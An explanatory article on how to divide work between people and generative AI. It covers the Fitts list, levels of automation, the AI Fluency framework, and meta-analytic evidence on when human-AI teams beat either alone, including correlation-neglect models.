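# Dividing work between people and generative AI: what to hand over, what to keep, and what still holds when the model changes

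## What does it mean to divide work between people and generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content in response to instructions. People who use it at work must decide which parts of a job to do themselves and which to give to the software. Psychologists and engineers have studied this kind of choice, which they call function allocation, since the mid-twentieth century, at first for air traffic control. The choice now arises in ordinary office work because one generative AI system can search for sources, write a draft and criticise the result.

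*AI Fluency*, a glossary from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes generative AI from software that only analyses existing data. A *model* is the trained system that does the work, and a large language model is one that has learned from vast amounts of text to understand and generate human language. The *prompt* is everything the user gives the model as input, including attached documents. An *agent* is a generative AI system that takes many steps by itself to complete a task, using tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet. The company behind a chatbot can replace its model without changing the chatbot's name or appearance, so a person may be working with a new model without having chosen it.

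### The four parts of a job

Take a market report. A company that makes electric bicycles wants to know whether to start selling in Poland, and a manager has a week to write ten pages about it. The work has four parts:

- *Framing* means choosing the problem, stating the goal, and supplying the context and the standard of success. The manager decides that the report is about commuters and not tourists, and that the board wants a yes or a no.
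- *Producing* means collecting the figures and writing the pages.
- *Checking* means examining each figure and argument in order to accept, correct or reject it.
- *Answering for the result* means signing the report, defending it before the board, and bearing the consequences if the market turns out to be half the size.

Each part can go to a person, to the AI or to both.

| Part | A person does it | The AI does it | Both do it |
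|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | The manager writes down the question and the standard of success | An agent with access to the sales records proposes the question | The manager gives a rough aim, and the AI asks about budget and rivals before it starts |
| Producing | The manager writes all ten pages | An agent searches, calculates and drafts | The AI drafts the market figures, and the manager writes the recommendation |
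| Checking | The manager traces every figure to its source | A second model compares the draft with the sources | The model flags doubtful figures, and the manager rules on them |
| Answering | The manager signs the report and defends it | An agent sends the report out and replies to questions, and no person reads it first | The manager signs, and the agent handles routine questions and corrections |

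AI is weakest in the last row of the table. An AI agent can reply to a complaint, but the board cannot dismiss the agent and a court cannot fine it, so a person or firm still bears the loss, whether or not anyone there read the report.

Three options for each of four parts already make 81 ways to divide this one job, but in practice researchers and designers return to a much smaller number. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions that people make with the support of language models, and identified 17 recurring ways to divide the work. They then tried different patterns on real clinical diagnostic cases and found that the choice of pattern can change the model's output for the same patient and the decision that follows, so the role a person gives the model is part of its input.

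### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a division of work is any good depends on what one compares it with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use two comparisons. Write H for the score of the person alone, A for the score of the AI alone, and T for the score of the two as a team. Then:

- augmentation = T − H
- synergy = T − (the larger of H and A)

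A team shows augmentation when it does better than people alone, and synergy when it does better than both people alone and the AI alone. In one experiment they discuss, people tried to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. People alone got 55% right, the AI alone got 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction before deciding got 69%. Augmentation was therefore 14 percentage points and synergy was minus 4. Over a thousand reviews, people with the AI's help would get about 140 more right than people alone, but about 40 fewer than the AI alone.

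Synergy is the stricter test, because its baseline is never lower than the person's own score. A team can have augmentation without synergy, but not synergy without augmentation. Which measure matters depends on whether the AI could be left to do the job alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation is a sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rules that out. Elsewhere, they argue, most people implicitly assume that a team should beat both of its members, because otherwise one would use the better of the two. A hotel site should therefore look at the synergy figure, minus 4, if it is free to let software filter its reviews, and at the augmentation figure, 14, if a person must decide each case.

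Experiments measure performance in different units, such as accuracy, minutes or quality ratings. To put them on one scale, the researchers convert each comparison into Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the first group did better by half a standard deviation.

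Measuring synergy also requires running the AI alone on the same task, which most experimenters don't do. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 comparisons of people with generative AI against people without it. Only 171 of these could also be compared with the AI working alone. Most of the evidence that generative AI helps people is therefore about augmentation, and doesn't show whether the person added anything to what the AI would have done. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that these scores also don't show what happens to learning or skills over a longer period.

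### From the Fitts list to levels of automation

The best-known attempt to say in general which tasks people should do and which machines should do is a list of eleven short statements published in March 1951. It appeared on one page of *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), in which ten psychologists laid out a research programme for the American board that was planning new air traffic control equipment. Engineers now call it the Fitts list, after the report's editor, Paul Fitts. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints it in full.

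People appeared to surpass the machines of the day in six abilities:

- detecting a small amount of light or sound
- perceiving patterns of light or sound
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts at the right time
- reasoning inductively, that is, from cases to a general rule
- exercising judgment

Machines appeared to surpass people in five:

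- responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely
- performing repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, computation included
- doing many different things at once

The list's writers qualified its literal advice, which is to automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. They warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and they recognised that cost, training and the upkeep of human skills might matter too. They also doubted that people are suited to most monitoring tasks, which is a concern for any plan to have a machine produce work and a person check it.

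Later researchers objected that the list has no place for tasks that people and machines do equally well, or that neither does well, and that it assigns each task permanently even though conditions change from hour to hour. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected the whole approach. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that automating one part of a job changes what people do in the rest of it and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. For example, a manager who hands over the job of collecting figures now has to judge figures that she did not collect, which was not part of her old job.

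De Winter and Dodou defend the list. They think it captures the most important regularity of automation, that it makes sense to automate a function when the machine surpasses the person, and they note that the more detailed methods proposed since then tend to apply only to narrow cases. Their defence works better for this rule than for the list's eleven statements, because the rule does not depend on the year, while the statements were explicitly about "present-day machines". At least two of the six entries for people no longer stand as they did in 1951, since a language model draws its abilities from patterns in huge numbers of examples, which is induction, and has taken in more text than anyone could read.

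Those entries took decades to become outdated. With generative AI, the same thing can happen between one model and the next. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) revisits an experiment in which consultants used AI on a task that needed critical human judgment. Those with AI were 19% less likely to reach the correct answer. The paper notes that the AI could not do that part of the work reliably, "at least in 2023". A list based on the experiment would have assigned the task to people, with no indication of when to reassign it.

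*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces the two columns with four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the market report, an AI might gather the figures without help, analyse them by a method the manager picks, offer three recommendations for her to choose from, and send nothing to the board by itself. The designer judges the chosen levels first by their effect on the performance of the people involved, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision.

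This suits changing models better than a list does, because a designer can automate one stage further when a model improves without changing the others. But it still starts from a task that is already defined. Everyone in air traffic control knows roughly what the system is for, whereas someone has to decide what a market report should find out. That framing happens before the first of the four stages, and someone also has to answer for the result after the last.

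### The modes and competencies of Dakan and Feller

A more recent scheme starts from the user of generative AI. Dakan and Feller (2025), in *The AI Fluency Framework*, drew on their research and their teaching at an art college in Florida and a university in Ireland. Free courses that they developed with Anthropic have had over 90,000 enrolments, so their vocabulary has spread well beyond the two campuses. They distinguish three modes of working with AI:

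- *Automation*: the AI performs a task that a person has defined. The manager asks for a summary of five company filings.
- *Augmentation*: the person and the AI define the task and carry it out together, in rounds. The two work out the argument of the report over several drafts.
- *Agency*: the person configures an AI to act independently later on, possibly for other people. The manager sets up a chatbot that will answer her colleagues' questions about the Polish market.

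Agency in this sense is different from using an agent. The colleagues' chatbot belongs to the agency mode even if it only answers one question at a time. When the manager specifies a single task and an agent spends three hours on it, the work counts as automation.

The framework has four competencies, each with three parts. *Delegation* means knowing the goal and the task, knowing what the available tools can and cannot do, and deciding who does which piece. *Description* means telling the AI what to produce, how to go about it and how to behave. *Discernment* means judging the AI's product, process and behaviour. *Diligence* means using AI responsibly, being open about its part in the work, and verifying and vouching for what one releases.

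Delegation and description cover framing, one of the four parts of a job, and also the decision about how to divide the work. Discernment corresponds to checking. Diligence is mostly about answering for the result, but Dakan and Feller also include fact-checking in it, so the line between discernment and diligence is blurred. No competency corresponds to producing. The scheme comes from research, teaching and course design. It describes what a user should be able to do, but it doesn't measure how much each skill improves the work. Usage data on the competencies appear with the evidence on working in rounds.

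Dakan and Feller use "augmentation" for a way of working, while Vaccaro and colleagues use it for a measured gain. The manager could spend an afternoon going back and forth with a model and finish with a worse report than she would have written alone, which is augmentation in the first sense but a loss in the second. She could also hand over one table with a single instruction and end up with a better report, which is automation in Dakan and Feller's terms but augmentation in the second sense. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) instead applies "automation" to an AI that writes new text from a brief specification and "augmentation" to an AI that edits a text by a human author. Below, "augmentation" on its own means the measured gain.

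### What it would mean for a principle to transfer

Suppose the manager finds that her reports improve when she has the model list its assumptions before drafting. The benefit of this practice is the report's score with it minus the score without it, for the same model and task. The practice transfers across models if the benefit stays above zero when she changes the model and keeps the task. It transfers across tasks if the benefit stays above zero when she keeps the model and switches from market reports to, say, job advertisements. A practice may transfer in one of these ways but not the other. The people can vary too, and Vaccaro and colleagues want to learn whether design principles hold across tasks, participants and AI systems, and whether they stay useful as the systems change.

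It is easy to forget to test the new model without the habit. If the manager moves to a stronger model, keeps her habit and gets better reports, the whole improvement may come from the model, and she can't know unless she runs that test.

A practice that works with one model can become harmful or unnecessary with another. Anthropic's glossary has entries for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user encourages the AI to work through a problem step by step, and for reasoning models, which developers have designed to work that way already. A user who learned the technique on an older model might find that it adds nothing on a newer one. Keeping the habit would do little harm, but a course that still taught it as a core skill would waste students' time.

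A principle is also more likely to survive a change of model if it claims less about what the model can do. Dakan and Feller describe their framework as independent of specific tools and platforms, and advice such as "know the limits of your tools" will hold for any model because it doesn't specify the limits. "Let the AI find the figures and let the person write the recommendation" is much more specific, and a new model could make it wrong. A rule such as "try the person, the AI and the team on a sample of the task, and use whichever scores best" falls between the two. It still holds when the model changes because it doesn't specify which will score best, but the manager has to run a new trial each time.

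## When do people and AI together do better than either alone?

People and AI working together usually don't outperform the better of the two working alone. On average, they do better than people alone but fall short of that higher bar. Some teams do clear it, and experiments offer several clues about when that happens.

### The average result

The largest body of evidence comparing a person, an AI and the two together on the same task is a 2024 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Vaccaro and colleagues. They registered their plan in advance and searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Papers had to report all three scores and enough statistics to calculate an effect size (here, a difference in Hedges' g). Of the 5,126 papers found, 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments, many with several conditions or measures,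 and yielded 370 effect sizes.

Augmentation averaged 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), and synergy averaged −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a team would score about 6 points more than people alone and about 2 points less than the better of the person and the AI. By the usual conventions, the gain is medium to large and the loss is small.

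Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that, on the measures the experimenters chose, a person alone or an AI alone would have done better than the teams in the sample. This is useful only to someone who knows which of the two to pick, because the baseline in each experiment is whichever turned out better. A firm that picks the wrong one can do worse than it would have with a team. In the fake-review experiment, for example, people alone did worse than people with the AI's help.

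The sample also leaves out tasks that the person or the AI could not attempt alone, because they have no baseline, although a team might be worth having for some of them. Many of the experiments report a single accuracy figure, which treats every mistake as equally bad, whereas a hospital might keep a doctor in the process to prevent a few rare but very serious ones. The results also vary enormously, and about 98% of the variation in synergy reflects something other than sampling error, so the average is a poor forecast for any one job.

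### Which tasks favour a team

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features that might explain this variation. Two of the strongest were the type of task and whether the person or the AI was better at it alone.

| Tasks | Average synergy (Hedges' g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding: choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating: producing open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
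| The person is better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI is better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The estimated gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. The researchers suspect that creative work suits a team because it combines parts that need insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI separate subtasks in advance. Synergy in those three averaged 0.22, but the interval of −0.42 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether splitting the work helps.

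Whether people or the AI do better alone makes a larger difference, of a full standard deviation. In a companion to the fake-review experiment, run by the same team, people classified images of birds. The interface and participant pool were the same, and the AI was again 73% accurate. People alone got 81% right, and people with the AI got 90%. Synergy was therefore plus 9 percentage points on the birds, compared with minus 4 on the reviews.

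If the person's mistakes and the AI's were independent, at least one of them would be right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews, so someone who always sided with the one who was right could have beaten the AI at both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This could explain why the two tasks came out differently, but the experiment did not measure that skill separately.

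Augmentation, by contrast, averages 0.74 when the AI alone outperforms people alone, compared with 0.64 for the whole sample. A firm that compares its staff's work with AI only to their own work without it may therefore see some of its largest gains on tasks the AI would have done better alone.

The contrast also means that a team's advantage can disappear when the model improves. If a new AI classified 95% of the birds correctly and people kept overruling it as often as before, the team might beat its old 90% but do worse than the AI alone. The task would then have moved from the third row of the table to the fourth, even though nobody's skill had declined.

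### Whether people get a chance to learn

The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference in synergy when the AI explained its answers or when it stated its confidence, though many designers have tried to improve teams in these ways. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn how to use such information. Someone who never finds out which answers were right has trouble learning when to trust the AI.

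They went back to the same 74 papers and recorded what practice and feedback each experiment offered. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback on outcomes, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. Only three of the ten examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

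Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper where the AI also explained its answers:

- With explanations and feedback, synergy averaged 0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. This rests on 24 effect sizes.
- With explanations but no feedback, it averaged −0.31, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11. This rests on 148 effect sizes.

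The loss from explanations alone is clear, while the gain from combining them with feedback is only a tendency. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no discernible difference.

Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is. Suppose an AI marks the phrases that made it call a hotel review fake. A participant who is told the right answer each time may notice that the AI is wrong whenever it relies on enthusiastic adjectives, and can overrule it in those cases. Without the answers, a participant can't tell whether the marked phrases are good reasons.

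None of the 74 papers measured the effect of feedback by giving it to some participants and not others, so this is still a comparison between studies. The studies that gave feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. If researchers tended to give it on tasks that people already do well, such as recognising birds, those studies would show higher synergy even if nobody had learned anything. Berger and colleagues checked for such differences by adding the other features from the 2024 meta-analysis to their model one at a time. The direction of the results stayed the same in all 12 versions, so no single one of those features is likely to explain them. But a combination of features could, or something that nobody recorded, and ten papers are too few to separate these possibilities.

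A causal test would randomly assign people using the same AI on the same task to receive feedback, explanations, both or neither. The closest evidence so far comes from three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on every case. Participants learned over time to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

Even if a causal test confirms the effect, many jobs don't provide such feedback. A participant in a bird experiment can learn the right answer within a second, but the manager with the market report may wait two years to find out whether her company should have entered Poland. By then, other things will have changed too, including the model. She could instead practise on old reports about markets where she already knows what happened.

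### How much of this concerns language models

Very little of the evidence so far covers generative AI. The search for the 2024 review ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and the experiments it found mostly used older kinds of AI, such as classifiers. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same papers, so their results have the same limit. A press release on their study, idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), says it is still an open question how the findings apply to language models, which could make personal feedback easier to provide.

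*AutoAnalysis*, the newer meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers only generative AI. AI agents search for peer-reviewed experiments, extract the figures and repeat the analysis as new papers appear. The October 2026 run included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Augmentation averaged 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61) and synergy averaged −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18), the same pattern as for older AI. Both intervals overlap with those from 2024, so the figures don't show that people have become better or worse at working with AI since then.

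The synergy figure deserves less confidence than the number of papers suggests, because it comes from only 54 experiments. Leaving out eight unusual ones shrinks the loss to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. Experimenters who include an AI-only condition may also choose different tasks from those who don't. The agents may also have made mistakes, although an agent from another model family checked the figures extracted from 30 papers and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size.

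Synergy and augmentation were both higher where the person and the AI handled different subtasks than where they did not. This agrees with the three experiments in the 2024 set, but it too comes from comparing different studies, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the risk that some would look important by chance. They treat the finding as a hypothesis for new experiments.

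Individual experiments with language models point in different directions:

- In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with advice from a language model. Their average score was 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of the person and the model, a gain of about 10%. A conventional ordering algorithm supplied a first recommendation in every condition.
- Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and the model GPT-4o alone got 71%, and people who could converse with GPT-4o did better than both. (They use "synergy" for the gain over the person alone.)
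- In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), researchers combined forecasts about new ventures from human experts and language models. No pairing of an expert with a model beat the best model alone. The experts and the models never interacted, so this is a test of pooling their answers and not of working together.
- In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), people or language models gave a model instructions for reproducing a page layout. The teams with a person ended further from the target, mainly because they got the proportions of the elements wrong, which are hard to convey in words.

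When an AI outperforms people working alone, teams of people and AI tend to do worse than the AI alone. The GPT-4o result is an exception. Participants in that study could question the model and ask it to clarify, while those in most of the older experiments could only accept or reject its advice. The pattern may therefore depend partly on how people received the AI's help, as well as on the AI's accuracy.

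### One person with AI, or two people without?

These experiments mostly paired one person with one AI, but firms often give important work to several people. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) compared help from a colleague with help from AI in a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. The researchers analysed the work of 791 employees, who spent a day in mid-2024 developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool that ran on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July sessions). Each pair had one person from the commercial side and one from research and development. Employees with AI received an hour of training in using it.

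Experts rated the quality of each solution from 1 to 10 without knowing where it came from. The gains below are in standard deviations of the scores of people who worked alone without AI.

| Who did the work | Solutions | Gain in quality | Share of solutions in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | (baseline) | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
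| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The gain of 0.37 corresponds to a rating about 10% higher. The benefit of AI for pairs is less certain, because the difference of about 0.15 between pairs with and without it was not statistically significant. Adding a second person to a person with AI did not meaningfully raise average quality.

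Pairs with AI produced the largest share of top solutions, more than twice that of people working alone without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe this as a "unique synergy" between human collaboration and AI, but Vaccaro and colleagues measure synergy differently. The evidence is also weaker than the table suggests, because the lead of pairs with AI over both pairs without AI and individuals with AI is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

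AI seems to have replaced part of what a colleague from another department contributes. Without AI, individuals from research and development proposed more technical solutions and those from the commercial side proposed more commercial ones. This difference disappeared when they used AI. Employees who rarely develop new products improved by 0.32 standard deviations when they worked alone with AI, while pairs of such employees without AI barely improved.

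AI did not seem to help people choose among ideas. Everyone produced five ideas, then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. The ideas chosen by people with AI were still better, because their five ideas were better on average. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that human judgment is still valuable for choosing ideas. But the experiment never had the AI choose, so it can't show that people choose better than the AI would. Participants also may not have asked the AI for help with this step.

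### What a design without an AI-alone condition can show

The lack of an AI-only condition also limits the main result. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the gain of 0.37 is good evidence of augmentation, meaning that access to AI improved people's work. Calculating synergy would also require a score for GPT-4 working alone from the same brief. On a scale where a person without AI scores 0, synergy for one person with AI is 0.37 minus the larger of 0 and GPT-4's score. If GPT-4 alone had scored 0.2, synergy would have been 0.17. If it had scored 0.6, synergy would have been −0.23, meaning that employees with AI did worse than GPT-4 alone.

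Records of how people used the tool don't show which is closer to the truth. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final solution, while others kept none. An employee who copied text might have contributed little, or might have spent an hour asking good questions and rejecting drafts first. Only a comparison with GPT-4 alone could distinguish the two.

Whether the gap matters depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to give its staff an AI tool has an answer for people who work alone, at least for early product ideas and a 2024 model. A company deciding whether one employee with AI can replace a pair has a partial answer, because average quality did not drop but pairs with AI may be better at producing exceptional ideas. The experiment offers no direct evidence on whether to let AI generate the first ideas by itself.

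The researchers could easily have added an "AI alone" condition by giving GPT-4 the same business problems and mixing its solutions in with the others before the experts rated them. But someone would still have had to write the instructions, decide which company data to include and choose which answer to submit. GPT-4's score would have depended partly on how well that person did this, so even an "AI alone" condition measures an AI with some human help.

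## Why does adding a person sometimes lower accuracy?

A second judge improves a decision only if that judge has evidence the first lacks, or at least makes different mistakes, and only if someone combines the two judgments well. On average, a person and an AI working together score below the better of the two working alone, so at least one of these conditions must often fail.

### Different evidence and different mistakes

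*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much a second judge can help. Suppose one person in a thousand has a certain disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one judge's flag is known, the probability of disease is just 6.5%, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. Flags from both raise it to 83.1%, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. If both always react to the same shadows on the same X-rays, the probability stays at 6.5% after the second flag.

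In practice, people judging the same cases make many of the same mistakes. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time, and majority votes among them were right 70.5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the votes would have been right 75.6% of the time, so shared mistakes eliminated about two thirds of the possible gain.

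A person and an AI seem to share fewer mistakes than two AIs do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares committees of three people with language models on test items about AI safety. The correlation between the mistakes of people and models was 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two models from different companies. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. Always choosing the correct answer when they disagreed would have raised accuracy to about 78%, but rules for choosing between the two answers did little better than the AI alone. To benefit from having different mistakes, a team needs some sign of which answer to believe.

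Sometimes two judges make too many of the same mistakes for combining their judgments to help much. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a limit on how correlated their errors can be. Above that limit, no rule based on the judges' confidence can beat the better judge. For example, two radiologists who learned the same habits at the same hospital and are each 75% accurate would probably exceed the limit if their errors had a correlation of 0.80. They could still gain from each other if the correlation were 0.40. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tests similar conditions on forecasting questions and finds that current models often don't meet them. Prompts designed to make a model's mistakes differ from people's had little effect.

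### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared evidence lowers accuracy more when the person doesn't notice that it is shared. They then treat the overlapping evidence as independent and count it twice, an error called correlation neglect.

A doctor and an AI must decide whether a patient has a disease. Before any evidence, the odds of disease are even. Both the doctor and the AI have a cue that is four times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it, which multiplies the odds by 4. Only one of them has a second cue, which is six times as likely in a patient without the disease and so divides the odds by 6. Anyone with both cues would put the odds at 4/6, or 0.67, which is a 40% chance of disease, and answer no.

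| Odds of disease | Only the AI has the 1 to 6 cue | Only the doctor has it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 4 | 0.67 |
| AI alone | 0.67 | 4 |
| Both cues, each counted once | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Doctor's odds × AI's odds | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| The same, with the AI's odds at a quarter weight | 3.61 | 0.94 |

Suppose the AI has the extra cue. It would have given the right answer by itself. But the doctor mistakes its 0.67 for a second opinion based on fresh evidence and multiplies it by her own 4. This counts the 4 to 1 cue twice and gives the wrong answer, 2.67, or a 73% chance of disease.

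If the doctor has the extra cue, the same multiplication makes her wrong on a case she would have got right alone. Some distrust of the AI helps here. If she gives the AI's odds of 4 a quarter of their weight, she raises them to the power 0.25, which gives 1.41. Her combined odds are then 0.67 × 1.41 = 0.94, just below even, so she correctly answers no, as she would have alone. Her odds are still too high, because the AI has no new evidence and deserves no weight. When the AI has the extra cue, the same distrust gives too little weight to the only new evidence and leaves her odds at 3.61.

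The doctor can't tell from the AI's verdict alone which situation she is in. She could if the AI listed its evidence, because she could then recognise the 4 to 1 cue as one she already had and count only the other.

### A model of overlap, awareness and trust

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general model. A person answers a yes-or-no question after receiving an AI's recommendation. Besides how accurate each of them is alone, the result depends on three quantities:

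- *Overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. It is one half when the AI has the extra cue in the example above, and 1 when the doctor has it.
- *Awareness* is the fraction of this overlap that the person allows for. At 1 she sees it correctly, and at 0 she treats the two sources as independent.
- *Trust* is the weight she gives the AI's evidence, as a fraction of what it deserves given the overlap she perceives. At 1 she takes it at full value, and at 0.25 she gives it a quarter of that.

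The model uses the logarithm of the odds, which turns multiplication into addition. Here *h* is the log odds from the person's own evidence, and *a* is the log odds from the AI's. A person with no awareness of the overlap calculates *h* + trust × *a* and answers yes if the total is above zero, as the doctor does in the example. A person with full awareness and full trust discounts the shared part correctly and, on average, does at least as well as either source alone. Any loss from working together therefore comes from how the person combines the evidence.

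For someone with no awareness, a weak AI does harm when

overlap > 1 − trust/2.

At full trust this means an overlap above one half, and at a quarter trust an overlap above seven eighths. Above these levels, a stronger AI can make the team less accurate, because at first it mostly gives the person more evidence to count twice. Suppose she is right 76.0% of the time alone, the overlap is 0.9 and she trusts the AI fully. As the AI's own accuracy rises from 50% (pure guessing) to about 65%, her accuracy with its help falls from 76.0% to 75.1%, according to the model's formula. After that, the AI's new evidence begins to outweigh the double counting. Her accuracy returns to 76.0% when the AI's reaches 73.6%, and once the AI's passes 76.8%, the AI alone is more accurate than the two together.

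The next table applies the formulas to other cases. The person is again right 76.0% of the time alone and ignores the overlap.

| Overlap | Trust | The team beats both members when the AI alone scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | up to 81.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | up to 80.0% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 73.6% to 76.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 70.8% to 76.6% |

More overlap between the person and the AI narrows the range of AI accuracy in which teamwork helps, at both ends. If the person trusts the AI less, a weak, repetitive AI does less harm, but a strong AI overtakes the team sooner. In these cases, a weak AI lowers the person's accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the loss from adding a person to a strong AI has no such limit because the AI may keep improving.

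A better model does not necessarily reduce the overlap between the cues it uses and those a person uses. If it only draws more cues from the same pool, the share of its cues that a given person already has stays the same on average. To lower the overlap, developers would have to train the AI on what people tend to miss.

### Splitting the loss in two

Kong and colleagues compare the person's accuracy with that of someone who combines the same evidence perfectly, and divide the shortfall into two costs:

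- correlation-neglect cost = perfect accuracy − accuracy with her actual awareness and full trust
- undertrust cost = accuracy with her actual awareness and full trust − her actual accuracy

Suppose the person who is right 76.0% of the time alone works with an AI that is right 80.7% of the time. The overlap is one half, but she ignores it, and she gives the AI's evidence a quarter of its weight. By the model's formula, she reaches 78.9%, which is above her own score but below the AI's. She would reach 81.2% if she trusted the AI fully but still ignored the overlap, and 81.4% if she combined the evidence perfectly. Undertrust accounts for 2.3 points of the 2.6-point loss and correlation neglect for 0.3, so a manager with these figures would work on trust first. When the AI is weak and the overlap is high, undertrust can raise accuracy because it limits double counting.

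Kong and colleagues measured these quantities with data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers answered each question, saw an answer from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and then answered again. Their overall accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers who saw GPT-4o's answers reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. Those who saw Llama's answers reached 79.5%, which was not significantly different from the 78.7% that Llama scored alone.

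Riedl and Weidmann found that people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone on questions in the same three subjects. Kong and colleagues included only cases in which the AI gave a definite answer, which may have raised the AI's score and could explain why the two studies' results differ.

The workers' main problem was that they trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence only 0.285 of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, double counting does harm only if the overlap is above 0.86, though the estimated overlaps were 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. The experiment therefore doesn't test the model's most surprising prediction, that a stronger AI can make a team worse. It also doesn't show precisely how aware the workers were of the overlap, but it rules out complete neglect. A researcher interviewed by MIT IDE, a centre for research on the digital economy, has separately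 found that people fail to account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's.

Kong and colleagues then simulated a better-calibrated worker. Whenever the worker and the AI disagreed, a statistical rule chose between their answers, using the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The researchers think this is because the real workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, and the rule could not.

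### The February version of the theory

The same six researchers had published an earlier version in February 2026, the Bayesian framework with the rare-disease example. In it, the benefit of an AI's help equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing it, so the help does harm when the penalty exceeds that value. The person has full trust and no awareness, and she estimates a quantity instead of answering yes or no. A weak AI does harm when the overlap is above one half, which is also the November threshold at full trust.

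The two versions differ when the overlap is very high. In the February version, a person who ignores the overlap can do worse with the AI's help than either she or the AI would alone. If the person, the AI and what was known beforehand are all equally informative and the overlap is 0.85, her average squared error with help is 0.52, against 0.50 for either one alone. Counting the shared information twice makes her overconfident, so her estimate moves too far from what was known beforehand. In the November version, she gives a yes-or-no answer, starting from even odds. Her answer depends only on which side of even she lands, so overconfidence by itself does no harm, and she always does at least as well as the worse of the two.

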